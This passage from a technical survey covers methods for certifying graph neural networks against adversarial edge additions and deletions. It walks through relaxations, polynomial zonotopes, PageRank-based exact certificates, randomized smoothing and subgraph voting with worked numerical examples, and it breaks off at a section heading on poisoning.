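All these exact results are for small networks. Lu and colleagues know of no tool with published exact results for GNNs beyond four layers and 32 units per hidden layer. They report that RobLight can handle more than four layers in graph classification, but they give no comparison because the other tools timed out on every case.

These methods still cannot handle edge additions in large graphs. For node classification, Hojny and colleagues test only deletions, as do Lu and colleagues, and GNNev is tested on a sample of additions that leaves out almost all possible edges. None of the three teams tested its tool against an attacker who may add edges anywhere in a citation network, even though intervals that ignore the budget are widest in that case.

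## Relaxations that keep edges, layers and degrees connected

Exact search keeps track of every dependence between edges, layers and degrees, but its running time can grow very quickly. Interval propagation is fast but keeps almost none of these dependences. Several methods between these two extremes keep one variable for each edge, or something close to it, and approximate another part of the problem. What they approximate determines how tight their bounds are and which networks they work for.

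### The error in a relaxed product

From the second layer on, a network multiplies an edge variable $a$ by a hidden value $x$ that may itself depend on edges. Exact solvers describe the product by four linear inequalities, which leave no error when $a$ is 0 or 1. A linear program also allows fractions, and then the inequalities permit values other than the true product. If $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the lowest value they permit is below $ax$ by

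$$\min\big\{\,a(x-l),\; (1-a)(u-x)\,\big\}.$$

This error is at most $(u-l)/4$. The product of the two terms is $a(1-a)\cdot(x-l)(u-x)$, which is at most $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{(u-l)^2}{4}$, so the smaller term cannot exceed the square root of that, $(u-l)/4$. The error reaches this size when $a = 1/2$ and $x$ is halfway between $l$ and $u$. The highest permitted value can be too high by the same amount.

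These errors add up in a sum over many neighbours. With ten unknown edges and hidden values between 0 and 4, the lower bound can be too low by 10. Loose intervals for the hidden values therefore also loosen a linear program that uses a single variable per edge.

In the earlier example of an undirected edge that acts in two layers, the first layer leaves node $u$ with the value $h = 1 - a$, the second multiplies this by $a$, and the margin is $1/2 - ah$. Interval bounds ignore the dependence of $h$ on $a$. The linear program keeps it by using the same variable $a$ in both layers, but it relaxes the product, so at $a = h = 1/2$ it allows a product of 1/2 instead of 1/4. Splitting the range of $a$ at 1/2 and solving a linear program for each half gives tighter limits. In the lower half, $h$ is at least 1/2, and the relaxed product cannot exceed 1/4. The upper half gives the same bound.

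| Treatment of the edge | Largest product | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interval in each layer | 1 | −0.5 |
| One variable, relaxed product | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same after one split | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The two real graphs | 0 | 0.5 |

The split turns a bound that narrowly fails into a certificate. Further splits cannot raise the bound above 0.25, because half an edge would give that margin.

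### Variables for the normalized weights

Zügner and Günnemann use this kind of splitting in their 2020 method for GCNs. The attacker may delete up to $q$ edges at each node and $Q$ in the whole graph.

Degree normalization makes the problem harder than in the example, because the weight of a message between nodes $i$ and $j$ depends on all the edges of both nodes, through the square roots of their degrees. This weight is not a convex function of the edge variables, so allowing fractional edges does not turn the problem into a linear program. Zügner and Günnemann therefore drop the edge variables and optimize over the entries of the normalized matrix $\hat A$.

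The edge budget then has to become a set of limits on $\hat A$. Let $n_i$ and $n_j$ be the numbers of neighbours of two connected nodes. Deletions can only lower the degrees, so as long as $q$ is smaller than both numbers,

$$0 \;\le\; \hat A_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{(n_i + 1 - q)(n_j + 1 - q)}}.$$

For two adjacent nodes with five neighbours each and a local budget of 3, the edge between them has an original weight of 1/6. The weight can rise to 1/3 if the attacker deletes three other edges at each node, and it falls to 0 if the attacker deletes the edge itself.

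Limits on single entries leave out some of the connections between them. A weight of 1/3 requires six deletions, so with a global budget of 4 the weight cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{15}$, or about 0.26. Entries in the same row also depend on one another. If all the neighbours of a node have five neighbours, the limits above would let all five messages have weight 1/3 at once, although the node has to lose three of those neighbours before any message can reach that weight. Zügner and Günnemann derive further limits for whole rows and for the whole matrix. The resulting set can still contain matrices that no graph produces, but every layer has to use the same matrix.

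### Solving the bilinear program

The method also relaxes ReLU with linear inequalities. What remains is a problem of the form

$$\min_{x,\,z}\; x^\top z \quad\text{subject to linear constraints on } x \text{ and } z \text{ together}.$$

In a two-layer GCN, we can think of $x$ as the weights of the messages into the target and $z$ as the hidden values those messages carry. The objective is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of $x$ and $z$ when the other is fixed. The program is "jointly constrained" because the hidden values depend on the same matrix as the message weights. In the example above, the joint constraint is $a + h = 1$. Removing it would allow $a = h = 1$, the combination that makes the interval bound fail.

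Branch and bound here splits the continuous ranges of these variables instead of fixing edges. The linear program at each step gives a lower bound on the minimum, and any permitted pair of $x$ and $z$ gives an upper bound. Halving the range of one factor halves the largest possible error in a product, and halving both quarters it. Zügner and Günnemann designed their own version of this search, which converges faster than the standard one and gives tighter bounds.

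Exact search over edges always ends because there are finitely many edges to fix, but a continuous range can be split forever, so finding the exact minimum may take infinitely many steps. A certificate needs only the sign of the minimum, so the search stops once the lower bound is positive or the upper bound is negative. A positive lower bound proves that the prediction is robust. A negative upper bound leaves the question undecided, because the solution may use a matrix that belongs to no graph or a hidden value that the real ReLU would not produce. The method is therefore incomplete even if it solves the bilinear program exactly.

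On Cora-ML, about 80% of searches stopped within 50 steps, counting those that ended without a decision. Zügner and Günnemann report that the method certifies up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation. Even a perfect certificate could not cover every node, because a single edge change can alter up to 11% of the predictions.

Zügner and Günnemann also used the certificate to compare training methods on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked graphs, did not seem to improve certified robustness to edge deletions. Only the robust training they had developed a year earlier for feature flips improved it consistently.

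### One price for every edge change

Budget-aware intervals let the attacker spend the full budget again at every node. One way to prevent this is to charge the attacker for each change. Let $k$ be the number of changes in an attack, $m$ the resulting margin and $\Delta$ the global budget. For any price $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$\min_{k \le \Delta} m \;\ge\; \min_{\text{all attacks}} \big(m + \lambda k\big) - \lambda\Delta .$$

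The inequality holds because the penalty for an attack within the budget is at most $\lambda\Delta$, which the last term offsets. This step, called Lagrange dualization, removes the global limit from the right-hand side. If the margin is a sum of contributions from separate nodes, the calculation can then find the worst choice at each node separately, using the same $\lambda$ for every node.

Suppose one deletion could lower the margin by 3 at the first node, by 2 at the second or by 1 at the third, and the attacker may make one deletion in total. A bound that allows one deletion at every node gives a reduction of 6. If we instead subtract a penalty of 2 from each deletion's reduction, only the first has a positive value left, which is 1. Adding back 2 for the one deletion allowed gives a total reduction of 3, which is exact.

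The penalty per change does not always give the exact answer. Suppose a node's margin stays the same after one change and falls by 2 after two. With a budget of one change, the true reduction is 0, but no penalty gives an upper bound below 1. The bound is the same as if the attacker could carry out half of the two-change attack. The method replaces the sequence 0, 0, −2 with its convex envelope, the highest convex function that is nowhere above it, which has the values 0, −1, −2.

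Jin, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks*, developed the first certificate for GCN graph classification under both local and global budgets. They combined Lagrange dualization with convex envelopes and computed the bounds by dynamic programming. Using the certificate with robust training increased the number of graphs they could certify.

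Graph classification suits this approach because the last step usually sums or averages the nodes. Ladner and colleagues note that Jin and colleagues normalize by the receiving node's degree, instead of by the square roots of both nodes' degrees as in the usual GCN. With this normalization, the weights at a node depend only on that node's edges. In an undirected graph, however, each edge belongs to two nodes, so calculations for separate nodes have to account for the shared edges.

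The method covers one-layer and two-layer GCNs. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020), which summarizes the referees' opinions, cites a new attack in the same paper as evidence that the bounds are tight. In the experiments, the attack and the certificate were both often tight, so the bounds missed little of the networks' actual robustness in those cases. This evidence applies only to these shallow networks.

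### Giving each unknown edge a name

Ladner and colleagues keep the usual GCN normalization and allow more layers, as well as noisy features. They give every unknown edge a weight anywhere between 0 and 1, exactly as interval propagation does, but they write it as a variable that keeps its identity throughout the network:

$$a_k = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 t_k, \qquad t_k \in [-1, 1].$$

All later values are then polynomials in the variables $t_k$. A directed path from $u$ through $w$ to $v$, with both edges unknown, is enough to show how this works. Nodes $u$ and $w$ start with the value 1 and $v$ with 0. In the first layer, each node adds its incoming messages to its own value, so $w$ then holds $1 + a_1$ and $v$ holds $a_2$. In the second layer, $v$ receives the new value of $w$ and subtracts its own. With a constant of 0.75, the margin is

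$$0.75 + a_2(1 + a_1) - a_2 .$$

Interval propagation places $w$ in $[1,2]$ and $v$ in $[0,1]$, so its lower bound is $0.75 + 0 - 1 = -0.25$. Substituting the named variables and multiplying out gives

$$1 + \tfrac14 t_1 + \tfrac14 t_2 + \tfrac14 t_1 t_2 .$$

Even the crudest bound on this expression, which lets each of the three terms fall to $-1/4$ separately, gives 0.25 and certifies the prediction. The true minimum is 0.75. The polynomial loses no information about the four real graphs, so setting each $t_k$ to −1 or 1 recovers their margins.

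The set of values that such a polynomial can take is a polynomial zonotope. The computer stores its constant, its coefficients and a table of exponents. For the margin above, the table is:

| Coefficient | Exponent of $t_1$ | Exponent of $t_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

In a matrix polynomial zonotope, each coefficient is a matrix with one entry for every unit of every node, so all nodes and units share the same $t_k$. Adding two of these sets, multiplying them by learned weights and multiplying them by each other are all exact. The method can therefore multiply an unknown edge by a hidden value without the error of up to $(u-l)/4$ that a linear program introduces.

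Activation functions and degree normalization are not polynomials of this kind, so the method replaces each with a polynomial plus an error term that covers the difference.

### A line for the square root of the degree

The degree itself is easy to represent, since it is a sum of edge variables. The GCN then needs $1/\sqrt d$, which Ladner and colleagues approximate by a polynomial, usually a line $p(d) = \beta d + \gamma$ fitted by regression. The largest error between the limits $l$ and $u$ can only occur at $l$, at $u$ or at the point where the curve and the line have the same slope,

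$$d^* = \left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2/3}.$$

Comparing the error at these three points gives a safe error term. The best possible line would have the following errors:

| Range of the degree | $1/\sqrt d$ at the two ends | Largest error of the best line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.000 and 0.707 | 0.019 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.707 and 0.577 | 0.005 |
| 10 to 11 | 0.316 and 0.302 | 0.0001 |
| 2 to 10 | 0.707 and 0.316 | 0.057 |

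One unknown edge at a node causes little error, but eight at a low-degree node cause more. The paper suggests higher-order polynomials for a closer fit. Part of the error comes from covering degrees that no graph has. With a single unknown edge, the degree is either $l$ or $u$, so a line through those two points would be exact for both graphs.

In the earlier triangle example, separate intervals gave a range about nine times too wide. If the unknown edge can take any value in $[0,1]$ but must have the same value in both layers and in all degrees, the output of node 1 lies between 0.88 and 1.03, the same range as for the two possible graphs. Allowing fractional values therefore adds no looseness in this network. The method's only remaining looseness comes from approximating the square roots, and Ladner and colleagues show a plot in which their set fits closely around the exact results for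 the two graphs.

### The price of keeping every dependence

Multiplying polynomials multiplies their numbers of terms. The normalized matrix is a product of three factors that all contain the unknown edges, so $h$ unknown edges can produce on the order of $h^3$ terms. Each message-passing step multiplies the hidden values by this matrix again. After $L$ steps, the number of terms can grow as

$$h^{3L}$$

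times a factor for the noisy features and the size of the network. The cost is thus polynomial in the number of unknown edges but exponential in the number of layers.

For a few edges, this worst case looks worse than enumeration. With ten unknown edges and three steps, $h^{9}$ is a billion, while there are only 1,024 graphs. The number of graphs, $2^h$, overtakes $h^9$ only at about 52 unknown edges. In practice the growth was much slower. On graphs with noisy features, Ladner and colleagues found that the time to check every graph separately soon became very large, while the time for their method remained low. One likely reason is that an edge affects only the weights near it, so most of the possible terms never arise. The method can also merge terms to save time, but this loosens the bound.

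The representation has no edge budget. Each $t_k$ varies freely, so the result covers every combination of the unknown edges, including the one that changes them all. Keeping dependencies does not impose a budget. In the earlier example of a sum with 1,000 possible harmful neighbours, the lower bound is still −1,000, because each edge occurs only once and there are no dependencies to keep. Ladner and colleagues instead treat the set of unknown edges as the attacker's budget, which does not describe an attacker who can change any two of 1,000 edges.

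Their experiments avoid the problem by choosing which edges are unknown. All the unknown edges exist in the original graph, so the attacker can only delete them. The fixed edges always include a spanning tree, which keeps all nodes connected. The networks had 64 units per node, used tanh instead of ReLU and had three message-passing steps unless stated otherwise.

Ladner and colleagues also added noise to the features of the protein graphs, but only 0.001, because they could easily find attacks at higher levels. In experiments with 50 sampled graphs each, the method verified almost all graphs from the Proteins dataset and a smaller share from ENZYMES. On Cora, where they left the binary features unchanged, it verified a high share of nodes with both two and three steps.

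The Cora result is notable because a single node can depend on a large part of the graph. To verify a network with $L$ message-passing steps, the method must include all nodes within $L+1$ steps of the target. The extra step is needed because the degrees of the outermost senders affect the weights of their messages. On average, this neighborhood contained about half of Cora's nodes. After each layer, the method discards the nodes that can no longer influence the target, so the running time varied greatly between nodes.

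These results show that a method can give each unknown edge the range $[0,1]$ and still produce useful certificates over three layers. They do not measure the improvement over interval bounds, since the paper compares the method with interval bounds only on the triangle. They also do not cover edge additions, where there would be far more unknown edges.

### Separating prediction from propagation

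Bojchevski and Günnemann choose a network in which a standard neural network computes class scores for each node from that node's own features, and a random walk then spreads these scores over the graph. Edges therefore never multiply values that earlier layers have already mixed and passed through a ReLU. At each step, the walker follows a random outgoing edge with probability $p$, which was 0.85 in the experiments, and otherwise jumps back to the target node $v$. The personalized PageRank score $\pi_v(u)$ is the share of time the walker spends at node $u$.

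The final score of the target is the average of all nodes' scores, weighted by these shares. Let $s_u$ be the score of the predicted class minus that of the rival class at node $u$, before the walk. The margin is then

$$m = \sum_u \pi_v(u)\, s_u .$$

Edges influence $\pi_v$ but not $s_u$, and there is no ReLU after the walk. The margin is therefore linear in the PageRank scores, although those scores depend on the edges in a complicated way:

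$$\Pi = (1-p)\,(I - p\,D^{-1}A)^{-1},$$

where row $v$ of $\Pi$ contains the scores $\pi_v(u)$ and $D$ contains the numbers of outgoing edges. The same reasoning covers label propagation, which spreads known labels instead of computed scores, and models that spread the features before applying a linear classifier.

This model, π-PPNP, is a variant of the network PPNP, whose normalization uses the square roots of both degrees. Bojchevski and Günnemann report that π-PPNP predicts about as well as PPNP. Ladner and colleagues object that results for the changed normalization verify the original network only if they include a suitable error term. The certificate is valid as it stands for someone who trains and uses π-PPNP itself.

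### Exact answers under local budgets

The attacker's problem is now a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses an action in each state to optimize a long-run total. The states are the nodes, and the action at a node is the choice of its outgoing edges. The attacker collects $s_u$ on each visit to $u$ and tries to minimize the total.

Letting an edge change between steps of a random walk does not loosen the bound, even though the walk can use the same edge many times. In this kind of decision process, some best strategy always makes the same choice at the same node, whatever happened before, so an attacker who could rewire the graph between steps would gain nothing. A GCN, however, has different learned weights in each layer and a ReLU in between. An edge that helps the attacker in one layer may therefore hurt the attacker in the next, and a bound that lets the edge change between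 layers becomes loose.

Bojchevski and Günnemann find the best strategy by policy iteration. For the current graph, let $x_i$ be the expected total that a walker collects from node $i$ until its next jump:

$$x_i = s_i + p \cdot \big(\text{average of } x_j \text{ over the nodes } j \text{ that } i \text{ points to}\big).$$

Solving these equations shows which edges are worth changing. Adding an edge from $i$ to $j$ helps the attacker if $x_j$ is below the current average at $i$, and deleting an existing edge helps if $x_j$ is above it. At every node, the algorithm makes the helpful changes with the largest effects, up to the local budget, and solves the equations again. When the choice of edges stops changing, the algorithm has found the exact worst case.

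Suppose $p = 1/2$ and the target has $s = 1$ and one fixed edge, to $u$. The attacker may add one edge from the target, to either $w$ or $r$. Nodes $u$, $w$ and $r$ have $s = 1$, $-1$ and $0$ and point only to themselves, so $x_u = 2$, $x_w = -2$ and $x_r = 0$. The average $x$ of the nodes the target points to is 2, so the target's own $x$ is $1 + \tfrac12\cdot 2 = 2$, and multiplying by $1 - p$ gives a margin of 1. Since $x_w$ is furthest below this average, the algorithm adds the edge to $w$, which lowers the average to 0 and the margin to 0.5. In the next round, $w$ is still the best choice, so the algorithm stops. The prediction is robust, with a worst-case margin of exactly 0.5.

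The best edges do not depend on where the walk starts, so one run for a given pair of classes covers every node. $K$ classes therefore need at most $K^2$ runs, which for Cora-ML means 49 runs for 2,995 nodes. With 10,000 unknown edges, the algorithm needed only a few rounds, which took seconds.

Because of this efficiency, Bojchevski and Günnemann could let the attacker add or remove any edge in a citation network except those of a fixed spanning tree, which left about nine million node pairs on Cora-ML. The exact tools for message-passing networks have not been tested in a comparable setting. The certificate is exact, so a real attack exists for every node it does not certify. More nodes were robust when the attacker could only delete edges, and π-PPNP was more robust than label propagation.

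The local budgets in these tests were quite restrictive, though. A node with $d_v$ outgoing edges had a budget of

$$b_v = \max(0,\; d_v - 11 + s)$$

for an attack strength $s$. At $s = 6$, a node with five or fewer outgoing edges has no budget at all, and nodes in Cora-ML average only 2.8. The attacker can then act only at well-connected nodes. At $s = 10$, a node may have one change fewer than it has edges.

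Lowering the follow probability $p$ makes the model more robust because the walker stays closer to the target, so distant edges matter less. For the values tested, this reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. Nodes were also more robust when most of their two-step neighbourhood belonged to their own class.

Training can use the exact margin. Once the algorithm has found the worst graph, the margin is linear in the network's scores, and its gradient is given by that graph's PageRank values. Robust training raised the certified share by around 13% at the attack strength used in training. On Citeseer, it also raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the training objective.

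### A global budget makes the problem harder

A global budget leaves the attacker fewer graphs to choose from but makes the exact problem much harder, because a change at one node then restricts the choices at others. With only local budgets, the attacker can treat the nodes separately. The global problem includes choosing $k$ links to raise the PageRank of one page as much as possible, for which no efficient exact method is known. Under standard assumptions, no efficient scheme can approximate the optimum arbitrarily closely either.

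Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore relax it. They add an auxiliary node for each unknown edge, which passes the walker on if the edge is present and sends it back if not. The unconstrained problem then becomes a linear program whose size grows linearly, as $2|V| + 3|F|$ for $|V|$ nodes and $|F|$ unknown edges. The local budgets add linear constraints. Counting changes over the whole graph requires products of variables, which the method relaxes with the same kind of inequalities as before. Here, these inequalities reduce to a single linear constraint.

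The looseness of that constraint has a simple interpretation. Let $x_i$ now measure how often the walk visits node $i$, and let $\bar x_i$ be an upper limit on it. Changing one edge of node $i$ uses up

$$\frac{x_i}{\bar x_i}$$

units of the budget instead of one. If the walk visits the node half as often as the upper limit allows, the relaxed attacker can make two changes there for the price of one. To keep this discount small, the method computes each $\bar x_i$ with the exact algorithm for local budgets, choosing the edges so that the walk visits node $i$ as often as possible.

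As with other relaxations, a negative bound does not prove that an attack exists, but one can test the relaxed solution's edges on the real model. Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the global budget only for edge deletions, and adding it certified clearly more nodes than local budgets alone. The running time grew linearly with the number of edges.

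## Certificates from random graphs and from voting over subgraphs

All the methods so far track the effect of edge changes through the network. They require bounds for the ReLU, the degree normalization and the products of edges and hidden values, and each method works only for the architectures that its bounds cover. Two other approaches avoid these bounds. They run the network on many altered copies of the graph, take the most frequent prediction, and prove that a few edge changes cannot alter the result of this vote. The proof uses only the counts of the outputs, so it works for any depth and any aggregation. The certificate applies to the vote, which is a new classifier, and not to the network that supplies the outputs.

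### Voting over random graphs

Randomized smoothing makes the copies by adding random noise to the input. Let $f$ be the original network, called the base classifier, and let $\phi(G)$ be a randomly altered version of the graph $G$. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that $f$ outputs most often:

$$g(G) = \arg\max_y \; \Pr\big(f(\phi(G)) = y\big).$$

When an attacker changes one edge, the noise often makes the same change or undoes it. The original and attacked graphs therefore produce many of the same random graphs, so their class probabilities cannot differ too much.

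The simplest noise flips every entry of the adjacency matrix with the same probability. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) points out that this works badly on sparse graphs. Its version of Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes with about six neighbours each. Flipping 1% of all entries would add about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per node, far outnumbering the real ones. A much smaller probability would preserve the graph but hardly ever delete an edge, so the certificate would cover almost no deletions.

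The method therefore deletes each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and adds each missing edge with a separate probability $p_+$. Because real graphs have few edges and very many missing ones, $p_-$ can be large while $p_+$ stays tiny.

### How far one edge change can shift the vote

Take $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.01$, and suppose $f$ predicts the winning class on 95% of the random graphs. The attacker now deletes one edge $e$. Only the probability that a random graph contains $e$ changes:

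| Random graph | Probability before the attack | Probability after it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains $e$ | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40 |
| Lacks $e$ | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The certificate assumes nothing about $f$, so it has to cover the base classifier that suits the attacker best. That classifier predicts the winning class mainly on random graphs that become rare after the attack. It does so on all graphs that contain $e$, which accounts for 0.4 of the 0.95. The remaining 0.55 has to come from graphs without $e$. After the attack, the winning class therefore keeps a probability of at least

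$$0.01 + \frac{0.55}{0.6}\cdot 0.99 = 0.9175 .$$

This is above one half, so the class still wins.

For an added edge, the two columns of the table swap. A random graph contains the new edge with probability 0.01 before the attack and 0.4 after it. The worst base classifier now predicts the winning class only on graphs without the edge, which leaves $0.95 \cdot 0.6/0.99$, or about 0.576. Two additions apply the factor $0.6/0.99$ twice and leave about 0.349, so the method can't certify them. With these probabilities, each deletion multiplies the possible share of other classes by 1.65, and each addition divides the share of the winning class by 1.65:

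| Edges changed | Lower bound after deletions | Lower bound after additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.918 | 0.576 |
| 2 | 0.864 | 0.349 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.211 |
| 4 | 0.629 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 0.389 | 0.078 |

The same vote withstands four deletions but only one addition. To withstand two additions, the class would need a probability of about 0.986 before the attack.

For $r_d$ deletions and $r_a$ additions together, Bojchevski and colleagues sort the random graphs into regions by the number $q$ of attacked node pairs whose state the noise has flipped. Within each region, the ratio of the two probabilities is constant:

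$$\Big(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\Big)^{r_d-q}\,\Big(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\Big)^{r_a-q}.$$

The calculation fills the regions in order of decreasing ratio until it has used up the 0.95, as in the example. There are only $r_a + r_d + 1$ regions, however large the graph is. In an earlier method for general binary data, the number of regions grows with the square of the input's length, so a graph with $n$ nodes could need up to about $n^4$ regions.

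Without further knowledge of $f$, no better lower bound on this probability exists. A bound below one half does not prove that an attack exists, because the real network may behave differently from the worst base classifier. With more than two classes, the winning class may not need half the votes. Suppose it has a probability of 0.8 and no rival has more than 0.05. One addition can lower the 0.8 to 0.485 and raise a rival to at most 0.424, so the prediction is safe. Bojchevski and colleagues used this comparison with the strongest rival in their experiments.

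### Why additions are so hard to certify

The values 0.6 and 0.01 suit node features, and Bojchevski and colleagues used them for words in the citation networks. When they certified changes to edges and features together, they set the edge probabilities to 0.4 and 0.00002. On Cora-ML, this adds about 160 random edges instead of the 79,000 that a probability of 0.01 would add.

With these settings, a class that wins with probability 0.95 withstands two deletions, with a lower bound of 0.6875, but a single addition reduces the lower bound to 0.38. Random graphs drawn from the original graph almost never contain the edge that the attacker adds, while 60% of those drawn from the attacked graph do. Votes on the original's random graphs therefore give almost no information about what the network predicts when that edge is present. Certifying one addition would require a winning probability above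 0.99998.

Small graphs tolerate more noise. On the molecule graphs of MUTAG, Bojchevski and colleagues used $p_- = 0.4$ and $p_+ = 0.2$ and certified a high share of predictions against both edge additions and deletions. At these settings, a class with probability 0.95 withstands three additions. Edge additions in large sparse graphs are thus a problem for smoothing as well as for interval bounds. Interval bounds are loose there because the number of possible neighbours is large. The smoothing bound doesn't depend on that number directly, but $p_+$ has to be tiny when so many edges are missing.

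### The error from sampling

Running the network on every possible random graph is infeasible, so the method estimates the probability of the winning class from samples. It computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for the probability behind a series of yes-or-no outcomes, and uses the lower limit in the rest of the calculation. At 99% confidence, this limit is about 0.9495 if the class wins on 950,000 of a million random graphs, and about 0.93 if it wins on 950 of 1,000.

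Bojchevski and colleagues used 1,000 samples to find the winning class and a million to bound its probability, with a 1% chance of error. The larger sample matters most for additions. Even if every sample gives the same class, certifying one addition with 99% confidence takes about 276,000 samples at the edge settings above.

The resulting certificate is sound only with high probability. The 1% applies to each node separately, so with 2,810 nodes, up to about 28 confidence intervals could miss the true probability on average. Not every miss produces a false certificate, since the bound may have slack. Lowering the chance of error requires more samples.

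### Results for smoothing and later work

Using separate probabilities for deletions and additions makes the certificates much stronger. For word changes on Cora-ML, a smoothed GCN withstood 2.03 deletions or 2.03 additions on average when both probabilities were 0.1, the largest common value that kept accuracy reasonable. With a deletion probability of 0.6 and an addition probability of 0.01, it withstood 9.99 deletions or 3.38 additions. Bojchevski and colleagues report that the difference is even larger for edges, but they don't give figures.

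Edges were harder to certify than features, and edge additions were hardest of all. The paper attributes this to nodes having few neighbours, which a few added edges from another class can easily outweigh. Of the three architectures tested, APPNP, which approximates the PageRank-based network PPNP, was the most robust to edge changes, while a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour was the most robust to feature changes. The paper concludes that none of the models was really robust, especially to edge changes.

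The certificates covered considerably more deletions when the noise only deleted edges ($p_+ = 0$). This is presumably because the network's predictions are more consistent when the noise adds no false edges. The formula can't be the main reason, because replacing a very small $p_+$ by zero barely changes the bound.

In a comparison on 50 random nodes, considering only edge deletions, smoothing certified many more nodes for smoothed PPNP than Bojchevski and Günnemann's relaxed PageRank certificate did for ordinary PPNP. The two methods certify different classifiers, so the difference may arise because the smoothed network is more robust, because the relaxation is loose, or both.

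Bojchevski and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate ignores everything known about the base classifier, including that neighbouring nodes often get the same prediction, and that it needs very many samples. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2022) moved towards gray-box certificates, which use some knowledge of how the network passes messages. Other work removed the random error by replacing random graphs with a fixed set of subgraphs.

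### Voting over fixed groups of edges

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *GNNCert*, a method for graph classification. It assigns every pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups with a hash function, which turns a text into a number in a fixed but irregular way:

$$\text{group}(i,j) = \text{hash}(\text{names of } i \text{ and } j) \bmod T + 1 .$$

Each group forms one subgraph, which has all the nodes and their features but only that group's edges. The network classifies every subgraph, and the final prediction is the class with the most votes.

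An edge's group depends only on the names of its two nodes, so adding or deleting the edge changes only one of the $T$ subgraphs and at most one vote. If an attacker could influence the grouping, for example because an edge's group also depended on other edges, one change might alter many subgraphs and the proof would fail.

Suppose 50 subgraphs give 34 votes for one class and 16 for another. Each edge change can at worst take a vote from the first class and give it to the second. After eight changes the result is at least 26 to 24, so the prediction stays the same. A ninth change could produce a tie at 25, which the class with the lower number wins. In general, a lead of $D$ votes withstands

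$$\left\lfloor \frac{D - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

edge changes, where $t$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The formula that Xia and colleagues print can be one change too high. In this example it gives nine even if ties go to the rival. The later voting papers handle ties correctly.

This certificate involves no sampling, so it holds with certainty. Xia and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible without information about the base classifier. They also report that GNNCert outperformed three smoothing-type methods, including Bojchevski and colleagues', on eight graph datasets. Training the network on subgraphs improved the certificates significantly, since a network trained only on whole graphs may classify subgraphs poorly.

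### How many votes one edge can move for a node

Li and Wang (2025) extend the method to node classification in *AGNNCert*, which offers two ways of dividing the graph. The first, also used in GNNCert, keeps all the nodes in every subgraph. Each node therefore receives one vote per subgraph, and one edge change again changes at most one of those votes.

The second division is meant for attackers who insert whole nodes. A fake account in a social network could connect to thousands of users, and under the first division those edges would spread over many groups. Li and Wang therefore treat each undirected edge as two directed ones and put all edges that leave a node into that node's group.

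If $u$ and $w$ belong to different groups, an undirected edge between them now appears in two subgraphs, as $u \to w$ in the group of $u$ and as $w \to u$ in the group of $w$. In the group of $u$, $w$ has no outgoing edges, so the message from $u$ stops at $w$ and this subgraph can change its vote only for $w$. Likewise, the other subgraph can change its vote only for $u$. If both nodes belong to the same group, only one subgraph changes. Each node therefore loses at most one vote, as Li and Wang state. The argument requires that the weight of a message doesn't depend on how many edges leave the sender. This holds for the GCN in their paper, which takes the mean of the incoming messages.

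The same reasoning applies to an inserted node. Its outgoing edges all lie in one group, so it can change at most one vote on any other node, even if it connects to the entire graph.

The count is different when the attack happens before training. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, by Li, Pang and colleagues, introduces PGNNCert, which trains a separate network on each group. Under the second division, an edge change alters the training data of two groups, so two networks may change, and each can change its vote for any node. One edge change therefore counts as two votes for node classification. It counts as one for graph classification, because each subgraph keeps only the nodes of its own group.

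Li and Wang report certifying about 70% of test nodes as both correctly classified and robust when a test-time attacker may make 200 changes. For graph classification, the figure is about 60% at ten changes. They also applied the method to a network of Amazon purchases with two million nodes and 51 million edges.

### Comparison with a classifier that ignores edges

A certificate for 200 edge changes covers far more changes than exact search has certified on citation networks, where ten deletions is already a large budget. However, a classifier that doesn't use the edges is robust to any number of edge changes, so a robust GNN is useful only if it predicts better than such a classifier.

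For node classification at test time, suppose a node has $d$ neighbours and there are $T$ groups. The node's edges lie in at most $d$ of the subgraphs. The node is isolated in all the others, so a message-passing network's prediction there depends only on the node's own features. The same network classifies the node in every subgraph, so at least $T - d$ votes are identical. If $d$ is less than half of $T$, these votes form a majority, and the winning class is the one the network would predict with every edge removed.

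Consider a node with six neighbours and 1,000 groups. At least 994 votes go to the prediction based on features, so that prediction withstands at least 493 edge changes. With 10,000 groups, it withstands at least 4,993. The prediction is the same in both cases. Running the model once with all edges removed from the graph would also give this prediction, and no edge change could alter it.

To withstand 200 changes, a node needs a lead of at least 400 votes, which requires at least 400 groups. The argument then applies to every node with fewer than 200 neighbours, which includes nearly all nodes in a citation network. On such graphs, the figure of about 70% mostly measures how well the network classifies nodes from their features. Dividing the graph into fewer groups makes more votes depend on edges, but it also lowers the number of changes the vote can withstand.

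A related limit applies to every certificate for a message-passing network, including exact ones. If a certificate allows the attacker to delete $d$ edges and the node has only $d$ neighbours, one of the permitted graphs isolates the node. The certified prediction must therefore equal the prediction from the node's own features alone. Certificates at such budgets may be correct, but they can't show that the edges improve accuracy.

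With a deletion probability of 0.4, smoothing makes more use of the edges, because a node with six neighbours loses all of them in only 0.4% of the random graphs. But smoothing can then certify far fewer changes.

The argument does not apply to graph classification, where every edge can influence the vote of its subgraph and no single prediction has a guaranteed majority. Judging the 60% at ten changes requires testing a classifier that receives all node features but no edges.

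### The same comparison for poisoning

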